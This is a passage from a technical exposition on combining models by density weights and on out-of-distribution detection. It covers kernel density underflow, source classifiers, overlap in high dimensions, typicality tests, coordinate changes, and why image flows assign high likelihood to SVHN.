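The standard remedy is to work with the logarithms of the densities and subtract the largest one from all of them before computing the weights. This leaves the weights unchanged, because subtracting a number from every logarithm divides every density by the same factor, which the rule cancels. If the log densities under two models are −5,000 and −5,100 and their z are equal, the model with the lower density gets a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the other gets practically all the weight.

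In the pixel example, a half-percent difference in distance is enough to produce a gap of 100, since a training image at a root-mean-square difference of 0.25 has an exponent 100 higher than one at 0.2513. The rule therefore follows whichever source contains the nearest training image. The careful choice of z hardly matters, because one of the zₖ would have to be around 10⁻⁴³ to offset such a gap.

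Giving one model all the weight can be reasonable. Mansour and colleagues also study a rule that always follows the source with the highest density, and their bound implies a loss of at most pε on any mixture of p sources. But the bound assumes correct densities, and a half-percent difference in pixel distance is weak evidence about which source an image came from.

If an encoder reduces each image to eight latent coordinates, with the same root-mean-square difference of 0.25 and the same bandwidth, the exponent is −8 × 0.25² / (2 × 0.1²) = −25, which a computer can handle easily. The half-percent difference in distance now changes the exponent by only 0.26, so the two models get weights of about 56% and 44%. The choice between them is now gradual, but its quality is limited by the information the eight coordinates retain.

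### Uniform components and wider bumps

Hoffman and colleagues use a version of the rule that cannot become 0/0. It adds a small multiple η of U(x), the uniform density over the input space:

h(x) = Σₖ [ (zₖ Dₖ(x) + η U(x)/p) / (Σⱼ zⱼ Dⱼ(x) + η U(x)) ] · hₖ(x)

When all the densities are zero at x, each weight is (η U(x)/p) / (η U(x)) = 1/p, so the combined prediction is the plain average of the models' predictions. Fixed-weight combinations like this one fail in the example with inputs a and b. There is no particular reason to trust the average on an input unlike any of the training data, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from any other prediction.

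The uniform component is there mainly for the proof. It keeps the denominator positive, so the predictor changes continuously with z, as the fixed-point theorem requires. It adds at most ηM to the loss, where M is the largest possible loss on a single input, so a small η barely increases the loss on mixtures of the sources.

In pixel space, the uniform component makes the weights change abruptly with distance. The nearest source gets all the weight up to a threshold, and beyond it the models get equal weights. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the uniform density is 1 everywhere. A Gaussian bump of width 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions has a density of about e⁴²⁵¹ at its centre and about e⁻⁵³⁴⁹ at a root-mean-square difference of 0.25. Its density falls below an η of 0.01 at a difference of 0.1664 and below an η of 0.000001 at 0.1666. The threshold therefore depends on the bandwidth and hardly at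 all on η.

Cortes and colleagues mention a simpler repair, which adds a small constant to the denominators only. If all the densities are zero, every weight is then zero and so is the output. A classifier's class probabilities would sum to zero, which is not a valid prediction but could serve as a warning. The weights sum to nearly one where the densities are large compared with the constant, and the sum falls toward zero as the densities shrink. With the uniform component, the weights always sum to one, so their sum cannot provide this warning.

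Widening the bumps also prevents underflow. In the pixel example, the bandwidth would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.36, more than a third of a pixel's full range. With bumps that wide, the sources can be told apart only if they differ on an equally coarse scale.

A one-dimensional simulation by Cortes and colleagues shows that kernel density estimates can rank sources incorrectly. One source has a broad cluster around −20 and a narrow one at 0, and the other has only narrow clusters, including a small one at 0. The first source has the higher true density near 0. With 1,000 samples and a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation (testing candidate values on held-out data), the estimates did not reproduce this ranking, because a bandwidth that suits the broad cluster flattens the narrow peak.

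### Densities on network features

In their image experiments, Hoffman and colleagues estimated densities on features from a late layer of a network rather than on pixels. They used Gaussian kernels, chose the bandwidth by cross-validation and left out the uniform component. They argue that simple estimates suffice because the densities only have to indicate the relative importance of each source. Bishop's method requires more, because it uses the level of the density and not just a comparison between sources.

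The density-weighted rule averaged 94.7% accuracy over seven digit test sets, compared with 84.0% for the equal average. On Office, a collection of photographs of office objects from Amazon, webcams and digital SLR cameras, the density-weighted rule averaged 84.7% and the equal average 81.6%. Every test set came from one or more of the sources, so these results don't show how either method performs on inputs that resemble none of them.

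The densities also have no common scale because they belong to different feature spaces. According to the paper's appendix, the features for each source come from the network trained on that source. The rule can correct for a constant difference in scale through z, which Hoffman and colleagues fitted to 200 labelled images per source, but not for a difference that varies from image to image.

### Estimating the source instead of the density

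Cortes and colleagues avoid density estimation altogether. They train a classifier to recognise which source an input came from, which requires no labels other than the source itself. They then put its estimate of Q(k|x), the probability that x came from source k, in the place of Dₖ(x). If the sources contribute equal amounts of data, Bayes' theorem gives

Q(k|x) = Dₖ(x) / Σⱼ Dⱼ(x)

With exact values, both versions of the rule produce the same weights because the overall density of the data at x, which is the hard part to estimate, cancels out.

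Their experiments favour the source classifier:

| Test | Equal average | Kernel densities | Source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean accuracy over seven test sets | 84.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| Digits, accuracy on all three sources combined | 80.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Product reviews, mean squared error on four sources combined (lower is better) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.59 |
| Adult census data, accuracy over two groups | not reported | 73.3% | 75.3% |

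The digit comparison is not quite even, because Cortes and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images per source and took the density results from the 2018 paper, which fitted z to 200. But they also compared the two methods with varying amounts of adaptation data, and the source classifier was consistently ahead.

In the census data, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the two sources are people with and without doctorates. The gain came entirely from people without doctorates, for whom accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.5%.

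For the product reviews, where the models predict ratings from the counts of 2,500 words, weighting by kernel densities was no better than a plain average. The problem is probably the density estimates rather than the weighting rule. When Hoffman and colleagues estimated the densities of similar reviews with simple language models based on pairs of neighbouring words, the error was 1.61, compared with 1.74 for the plain average. Kernel estimates are unlikely to be accurate with so many word counts and only 1,600 training reviews per source.

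The theoretical bounds also favor the source classifier. Apart from the terms for estimation error, the bound is pε for the source classifier and ε^(1/4) · M^(3/4) for kernel densities. With three sources (p = 3), ε = 0.01 and M = 1, these are 0.03 and 0.32. The kernel bound also grows exponentially with the largest ratio between a bump's heights at two points, which is at least e⁹⁶⁰⁰ in the pixel example. Kernel densities may still do well, but an upper bound this loose does not guarantee it.

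The source classifier estimates which source an input most resembles, so its weights sum to one even if the input resembles none of them. Suppose that two sources are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and 1. At x = 1, the source centred on 1 gets a weight of 88%. At x = 10, it gets 99.9999998%, although its own density there is only about 10⁻¹⁸. This source is by far the more likely of the two, but the input is unlike the training data of either model.

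Exact densities would give the same weights, since the rule divides by their total. But the density-weighted rule has to compute that total, Σⱼ zⱼ Dⱼ(x), and a low total is the warning sign that Bishop proposed. A source classifier never computes the total, so a system that uses such a classifier to choose among models still needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing a model by reconstruction error

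Training a source classifier requires data from all the sources at once. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) considers a system that learns one task after another and cannot keep the old data. Retraining a single network on each new task makes it forget earlier ones. After learning to classify scenes, then birds, then flowers, such a network averaged 58.2% accuracy on the three tasks. Separate networks averaged 68.5% if someone always selected the right one, so a good automatic selector would be valuable.

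Their selector trains a small autoencoder for each task. Each autoencoder reconstructs a new image's features, which come from AlexNet, an image network trained on ImageNet. The system then uses the model whose autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error. The errors are comparable because all the autoencoders use the same features and the same scaling, based on ImageNet statistics. This avoids the problem of comparing densities measured in different spaces.

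Aljundi and colleagues convert the errors into confidences with the formula

pᵢ = exp(−eᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ/2)

where eᵢ is the reconstruction error of autoencoder i. These confidences also sum to one. Errors of 1 and 3 give confidences of 73% and 27%, and so do errors of 101 and 103, although in the second case neither autoencoder can rebuild the image properly. Only the raw errors show that something is wrong.

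Expert Gate includes an absolute comparison for whole tasks. When data for a new task arrive, it trains a new autoencoder on them and checks how much worse an older one does on the same data. If the new autoencoder has an average error of 10 and the old one 11, the error is 10% higher and the relatedness of the tasks is 0.9. If the old one's error were 20, the relatedness would be 0. The new autoencoder provides a benchmark for how well these data can be reconstructed, but there is no such benchmark for a single unfamiliar input at test time.

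### Overlap between sources with many features

Models can share the weight for an input only if more than one source could plausibly have produced it. In causal inference, the corresponding requirement is called overlap. To estimate a treatment's effect by comparing treated and untreated people, researchers need people with the same characteristics in both groups. Strict overlap means that the probability of treatment, given a person's characteristics, always stays within fixed limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9. If the groups are the same size, these limits keep the ratio of their densities between 1/9 and 9.

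*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of characteristics grows. If the probability of treatment must stay between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above 90%, however many characteristics it uses. With d independent characteristics, each with a standard deviation of 1, the group means can differ by at most 2.67/√d on average. That is 0.27 for 100 characteristics and 0.05 for 3,072. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), adding characteristics makes it more plausible that the analysis has accounted for every relevant difference between the groups, but it also makes treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible.

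The restriction is looser when the characteristics are highly correlated, so that most of their variation lies in a few directions. This is partly true of images, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Two sets of photographs could differ in overall brightness and still overlap.

The weights in pixel space can therefore be abrupt even when the densities are exact rather than kernel estimates. Suppose that each of 3,072 independent Gaussian features has a mean 0.1 standard deviations higher in one source than in the other. A typical input is then about five million times as dense under its own source. This does no harm for inputs from one of the sources, because the rule picks the right model. But it also means that the bound for other targets covers few of them. If a target's density is nowhere more than three times that of a mixture, a similar calculation shows that the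 means of 3,072 independent features can differ by at most 0.026 standard deviations on average.

If two sources do not overlap in the full set of features, compressing the features can make them overlap only by discarding information that distinguishes them. This follows from a point made by D'Amour and colleagues, that if a summary keeps everything about the characteristics that predicts treatment, overlap in the summary implies overlap in the full set. The discarded information may be only the type of camera, or it may be the reason one model works on an input and the other does not.

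## An exactly known density that still misranks outliers

Most of the trouble so far came from poor density estimates. If we knew the exact density of the training data, the success of Bishop's rule would depend only on whether low density is the right sign of an unfamiliar input.

### A Gaussian in 100 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The log density at a point x is

log p(x) = −50 · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

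where ‖x‖² is the squared distance from the origin, the sum of the 100 squared coordinates. In a random sample each squared coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Most samples therefore lie close to √100 = 10 from the origin, and about 95% of them lie between 8.5 and 11.3.

The log density at the origin is −50 · log(2π), or about −92. At a typical sample it is 100/2 = 50 lower, about −142. The density at the origin is therefore e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical sample. Yet only about one sample in 10¹⁵ falls within a distance of 5 of the origin.

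This happens because a thin shell at distance r from the origin has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹. Between distances 5 and 10, the density falls by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but the shell's volume grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* illustrates the effect with 100,000 draws from this distribution. Even the closest of that many draws would usually be about 7 from the origin.

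Suppose the data are 10-by-10-pixel patches of television static, in which every pixel varies independently around mid-grey. The origin is then a patch of plain mid-grey. Someone could watch the static for a lifetime without seeing anything like it. Most people would call such a patch an anomaly, but under Bishop's rule it would be the most normal patch possible.

### The typical set

The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its samples, which is about 142 here. The typical set contains the points whose log density is close to that average:

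|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

With ε = 14, this means a squared distance between 72 and 128. This shell holds about 95% of the samples. The origin is far outside it, because its log density differs from the average by 50. A typicality test flags every input outside the typical set, whether its density is too high or too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed such a test for image models, but researchers still dispute whether typicality explains those models' failures.

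The textbook definition of the typical set averages the log density over a long sequence of independent samples, and the guarantee that the set contains nearly all the probability applies to such sequences. For the guarantee to apply to a single input, the log density has to concentrate around its average. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) know of proofs of this concentration only for log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, and for certain long random sequences with stable statistics, neither of which describes photographs.

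Log densities may not concentrate near their average. Suppose that half the samples come from the 100-dimensional Gaussian above and half from one with twice the standard deviation. The first half have log densities near −143 and the second half near −212, so the average is about −177. With ε = 14, the "typical set" contains well under 1% of the samples.

A typicality test can also miss obvious outliers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first two coordinates are a random pair whose squares add up to 2, and every later pair repeats them. In 100 dimensions, the point's squared distance from the origin is exactly 100, which makes it as typical as possible under a standard Gaussian, although no real sample would contain the same pair 50 times. The Gaussian's density depends only on distance from the origin, so a test that uses only the density cannot detect the repetition.

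### Rearranging the densities

The origin also looks normal partly because of how we measured volume. If we describe each point by its distance from the origin and its direction, the density gains a factor of r⁹⁹ and is highest near a distance of 10, where the samples are. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) use this and other changes of coordinates in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to argue that even an exact density is the wrong quantity to rely on.

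A dartboard shows the mechanism in one dimension. Darts land evenly over a round board of radius 1, and a detector receives only x, a dart's distance from the centre. The fraction of darts that land within x of the centre is x², so the density of x is 2x. The detector could instead receive x² or x⁴, since either determines x exactly. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the transformation, which for x⁴ is 4x³.

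| Distance from the centre | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The transformation does not change the probability of any event. A dart lands between 0.1 and 0.3 from the centre 8% of the time, and its x⁴ lies between 0.0001 and 0.0081 equally often, because these are the same darts. But a detector that flags the 5% of darts with the lowest density will flag those within 0.22 of the centre if it measures x, and those more than 0.97 from the centre if it measures x⁴. If it measures x², all the densities are equal and it has no basis for flagging any dart.

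Le Lan and Dinh prove that such rearrangements have almost no limit. Their first result assumes a density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. For any score that varies continuously across the region and never drops below some fixed positive number, there is a continuous and invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals its score. This change leaves all the coordinates except the last one alone, and stretches the last one at each point by a factor of the old density divided by the desired score. If, for example, the score were low on a ball of ordinary inputs and high everywhere else, Bishop's rule would flag those ordinary inputs and pass every outlier.

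Typicality tests are just as vulnerable. If we replace each coordinate of the 100-dimensional Gaussian with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below it, the samples fill a unit cube evenly, with the grey patch at its centre. The density is 1 everywhere in it, so every point in the cube, including the grey patch, has exactly the average log density and passes the test.

Fixing the distribution in advance does not prevent this in two or more dimensions, even if, as in normalising flows, the coordinates are chosen so that the data are standard Gaussian. Le Lan and Dinh's second result shows that, for a positive density on a convex region and any two points in the region's interior, some continuous and invertible map swaps the two points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

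The proof first flattens the distribution into a uniform one, as with the cube. It then rotates a small neighbourhood around the midpoint between the two points. (A linear stretch beforehand makes sure that the neighbourhood fits.) The rotation is a half turn at the points' distance from the midpoint, which swaps them, and it gradually decreases to zero further out. Rotation does not change volumes, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first steps restores its original shape and entropy. If only one of the two points was typical before, the other is now the typical one.

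### How much invariance to ask for

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on which invertible representation of it the detector receives. For example, a photograph is equally anomalous in two lossless file formats. By the second result, any two interior points can trade places without changing the distribution. A method that obeys the principle and uses only the distribution must therefore flag either all interior points or none.

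This could be an argument against density, or a sign that the principle is too strong. I think the second reading is at least as natural, but either way a useful detector needs some information besides the training distribution.

The problem also arises without a contrived transformation. Le Lan and Dinh generate pixels with three colour values each. Nearly all are close to black, with values spread over a 10 × 10 × 10 cube, so their density is about 0.001. About one pixel in a thousand is white, with values confined to a cube of volume 1, so the density of the white pixels is also about 0.001. One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a density of 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but the dark grey ones, which are hard to tell from black, have the lowest density.

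### When low density is the best score

The training density p_I does not determine where OOD inputs fall. If we also know their density p_O, we can score inputs by the Neyman–Pearson ratio r(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x), which catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026).

Järve and colleagues work out when Bishop's rule gives the same ranking. Suppose that a share α of incoming inputs is OOD. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input x is OOD is

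α p_O(x) / (α p_O(x) + (1 − α) p_I(x)) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α r(x)))

This rises with r(x) whatever α is, so nobody needs to know how common OOD inputs are in order to rank them.

For low density to be an equally good score, r(x) must depend on x only through p_I(x), and it must fall as p_I(x) rises. Write r(x) = g(p_I(x)) for some decreasing function g. Multiplying both sides by p_I(x) gives

p_O(x) = p_I(x) · g(p_I(x))

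The right-hand side is the same for any two points with the same training density, so their OOD densities must be equal too. In the simplest case, the OOD density is uniform and the ratio is a constant divided by p_I(x).

The ratio rises steadily as the training density falls if the OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. It also does so if the training data are standard Gaussian and the OOD inputs come from a wider Gaussian with the same centre.

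Suppose that OOD inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 20 in the 100-dimensional space. The share of them within 8.5 of the origin is (8.5/20)¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁷. Bishop's rule is wrong about the grey patch, but under this assumption inputs like it almost never occur, so the mistake has almost no effect on detection. A typicality test would do slightly worse, because some of its false alarms fall on the inner side of the shell, where there are almost no OOD inputs to detect.

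Now suppose the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation, like static with the contrast turned down. They lie about 5 from the origin and have log densities around −104, compared with −142 for the training data. Bishop's rule ranks nearly all of them as more normal than nearly all training samples, so its AUROC is close to 0. The best OOD score here is *high* density. The training density is exact in both cases, and only the OOD inputs differ.

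### A representation as an assumption about OOD inputs

On the dartboard, each choice of measurement is right for a different kind of OOD dart:

- If the OOD darts are uniform in x, too many of them land near the centre. Flagging low densities of x is optimal, with an AUROC of 2/3.
- If they are uniform in x⁴, too many land near the edge. Flagging low densities of x⁴ is optimal, again with an AUROC of 2/3, while flagging low densities of x would score 1/3.
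- If they are uniform in x², they have the same distribution as the training darts, and no detector can beat guessing.

Anyone who fits a density in some space and flags low values therefore assumes that OOD inputs are spread roughly evenly in that space, or at least that they become more common relative to in-distribution inputs as the training density falls. Choosing between pixels and an encoder's features determines the space in which this assumption has to hold.

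Järve and colleagues conjecture that a suitable space exists. The flattening map from the cube example produces one if it is constructed for the OOD distribution instead of the training distribution, because it then makes the OOD inputs uniform. This works provided that the OOD density is positive throughout a convex region that contains the training data. But constructing the map requires knowing the OOD density, and anyone who knew it could use the ratio directly.

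Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. For example, if all the OOD inputs have scores near the median in-distribution score, a detector's AUROC is about 0.5.

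Another option is to state the assumption explicitly by choosing a background density for the OOD inputs and ranking inputs by the ratio of the data density to the background density. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ranking is the same in every coordinate system. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends ratios as a principled method, not just a patch for density's failures. But the ratio is only as good as the background density, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that choosing one means guessing how anomalies are distributed.

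### Are the coordinates really arbitrary?

Le Lan and Dinh construct their most damaging transformations from the training density and the desired wrong answer, so a representation that suits the task is unlikely to resemble them. They acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. However, pixel values already reflect many choices made for other reasons, such as how the camera's sensor was tuned, how the image was processed and how it was shrunk to 32 × 32.

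Even among meaningful coordinates, the choice affects which points have the highest density. Income in dollars and the logarithm of income are both sensible measurements. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $50,000 and a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, the density peaks at about $18,000 when income is measured in dollars and at $50,000 when it is measured in logarithms. Le Lan and Dinh argue more generally that the problem persists even if a representation keeps only the relevant information and gives each meaningful variable its own axis.

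Features that are meaningful for the task can still be poorly suited to OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a model to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Its features may separate trucks from cars very well and still place dogs among the trucks.

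### Disjoint supports

A stronger reply assumes that the training data and the OOD inputs have disjoint supports, so the training density is zero at every OOD input. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter this, because zero divided by a slope is still zero. A dart in the wall has zero density whether we measure x, x² or x⁴. An exact density would then separate the two groups perfectly in any coordinates, so any failure would have to come from the estimate. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this assumption leads Zhang and colleagues to blame the failures of image models on poor estimates.

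Le Lan and Dinh answer that any Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere, and that intuition about high-dimensional distributions is too unreliable to justify assuming disjoint supports. The point about noise is correct but proves little. If we measure the darts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the density at a distance of 2 is of the order of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. To rank such a dart above the ones on the board, a change of coordinates would have to compress the region around it by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ relative to the board, which no camera or file format does.

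Their doubt that the supports are disjoint is more convincing, especially for similar datasets. Wang and colleagues had to remove the vehicles and most of the animals from CIFAR-100 to get OOD images that differed clearly in subject from CIFAR-10. Disjoint supports are much more plausible for dissimilar datasets, such as house numbers and photographs of animals.

Even where the supports are disjoint, the guarantee holds only for invertible maps. An encoder that discards information can map a training image and an OOD image to the same point, and any density fitted to the features gives both images the same value.

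## Image models that rate unfamiliar images above their training data

Neural networks trained on photographs make an error much like the Gaussian's with the grey patch. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow published that year, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then computed its density for the house numbers of SVHN. The house numbers got higher densities than the training images. Choi and Jang independently reported the same result.

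The usual unit for such scores is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives an image, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
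| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. Going by the average log densities, the model assigns a house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image. The model was a smaller version of Glow that fit on one graphics processor, but its CIFAR-10 score was close to the published version's 3.35 bits per dimension, so the gap is not simply the result of a bad fit.

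The whole range of SVHN scores was shifted, so the result did not come from a few extreme images. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its training data. One trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to the two CIFAR sets. PixelCNN and a VAE failed on both pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

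The failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns lower densities to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, as Bishop's rule requires. An explanation has to account for this asymmetry and for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers.

Later models still fail when low density is used to tell SVHN from CIFAR-10. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.026 for ResFlow, a flow design from 2019. Results vary more on other dataset pairs. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, Kamkari's flow scored 0.073 and the diffusion model 0.240, but ResFlow scored 0.880. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images and copied them into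 three colour channels, so either the model or the preprocessing could explain the difference.

### Same mean, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on the means and variances of the pixels. Let p be the model's density, p* the training distribution and q the distribution of the unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, so suppose that both averages equal x₀. A second-order expansion of log p around x₀ then gives

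E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

Here Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two sets of images, ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log density at the average image, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the log density curves downwards in every direction, images that vary less around x₀ have a higher average log density. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the log density at a distance x from the mean is x²/2 lower than at the mean, so data with a variance of 0.5 score 0.25 higher on average than data with a variance of 1. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 768.

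Applying the formula to a flow is harder, because a flow's density is a Gaussian factor multiplied by a stretching factor. In Glow, SVHN did slightly worse than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian factor and much better on the stretching factor. To find out whether stretching was to blame, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches volume equally around every image. SVHN still came out ahead. For this version, the formula reduces to

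(1/(2σ²)) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the three α values depend on the learned weights. The other numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variances of CIFAR-10, added up over each colour channel, exceed those of SVHN. The expression cannot be negative, so it predicts the failure whatever weights the model learns. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

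As the formula predicts, moving the pixels of either dataset closer to mid-grey raised its density. The formula also accounts for the asymmetry, since CIFAR-10 varies more than SVHN. But the expansion is accurate only near the average image, which no photograph resembles, and Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude. It also leaves out most of what distinguishes one kind of image from another. A set of single-colour images can have pixel variances as large as those of static if the colours cover the full range, yet Glow rates single-colour images extremely high and static extremely low.

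### Simple images score high

That contrast fits a different explanation, that density depends mainly on how simple an image is. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve datasets. Single-colour images had the highest densities, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, all of which have large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest density, followed by traffic signs and small ImageNet photographs.

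They then made noise simpler in steps by averaging the pixels of random images over blocks of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and so on up to 32 × 32, and enlarging the results to the original size. The density rose at every step. Averaging also reduces the contrast of the noise, so this experiment does not separate the effects of simplicity and low variance.

A more general test uses an image's compressed file size, L(x), as a rough measure of its complexity, because regular patterns take fewer bits to store. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and compressed size was below −0.9 with every compressor tried. An ordinary image compressor would therefore detect OOD images about as well as the neural network.

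Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size, with D as the number of dimensions and L(x) in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/D) · log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher score marks an image as more unusual. Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.2. Their scores are −1.6 and −0.8, so the house number counts as more unusual, although the model assigns it a higher density. The score is a density ratio with the compressor as the background density.

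With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, for MNIST from 0.001 to 1.000, and for CIFAR-100 from 0.582 to 0.736. Part of the CIFAR-100 result reflects the difference between images the model had trained on and images it had not, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with CIFAR-10 training images. Even CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 when compared with those training images by the same score.

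Ren and colleagues (2019) attribute these high likelihoods to the background of an image, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. According to Serrà and colleagues, Ren's method trains a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images and scores an input by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. If the alterations spoil the subject but leave the background statistics intact, the background's contribution cancels. This works only if both models capture the background equally well.

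Kamkari and colleagues retested both corrections with their own flow. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the complexity correction raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.835, but Ren's ratio raised it only to 0.299. When the flow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, density alone scored 0.987, and both corrections made the result worse. The complexity correction scored 0.771 and the ratio 0.302. Papers often leave out pairs like this, where density alone works, so their results don't show the drop.

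### A typicality test on images

If house numbers lie outside the typical set, as the grey patch does, that would explain both their high densities and their absence from the model's samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this idea into a test for a batch of M images:

ε̂ = | (1/M) · Σₘ (−log p(xₘ)) − Ĥ |

The entropy estimate Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images. The test flags the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold, set at the 99th percentile of ε̂ over many random batches of M held-out images.

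For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It was less sensitive for a Glow trained on ImageNet, where it flagged 2% of two-image CIFAR-10 batches and 74% of 25-image ones. It failed for a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, where it flagged only about 1% of the letter batches, whatever their size. The two sets had almost identical distributions of log densities, so a test that uses only the density cannot tell them apart. The same kind of overlap occurred for a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10.

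A deployed system usually has to evaluate one image at a time. Kim and Yoon compared several scores on single images, using ResFlow for all of them. The table shows the AUROC for five of their ten dataset pairs, with the training set listed first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | FashionMNIST, MNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
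| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Distance from average log density | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Each correction greatly improves detection on SVHN but makes it worse than guessing on some other dataset pair. Someone who knew which kind of OOD image to expect could choose a suitable correction, but without that knowledge no score in the table is reliable.

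*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the typicality idea. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method computes several statistics for each image, fits a density to their joint values on the training data, and flags images with unusual combinations of values. This approach is more flexible, but it does not beat plain density on every OOD set.

Success on SVHN is also weak evidence for the theory behind the test. A two-sided test flags SVHN's house numbers because the model gives them unusually high densities, and it would flag them whether or not those densities were correct.

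### Flows that learn local pixel patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in the architecture of flows. According to Kamkari and colleagues, both this work and a 2020 study by Schirrmeister and colleagues showed that image flows rely on fine local detail and on correlations between neighbouring pixels. These are much the same in photographs of frogs and of house numbers.

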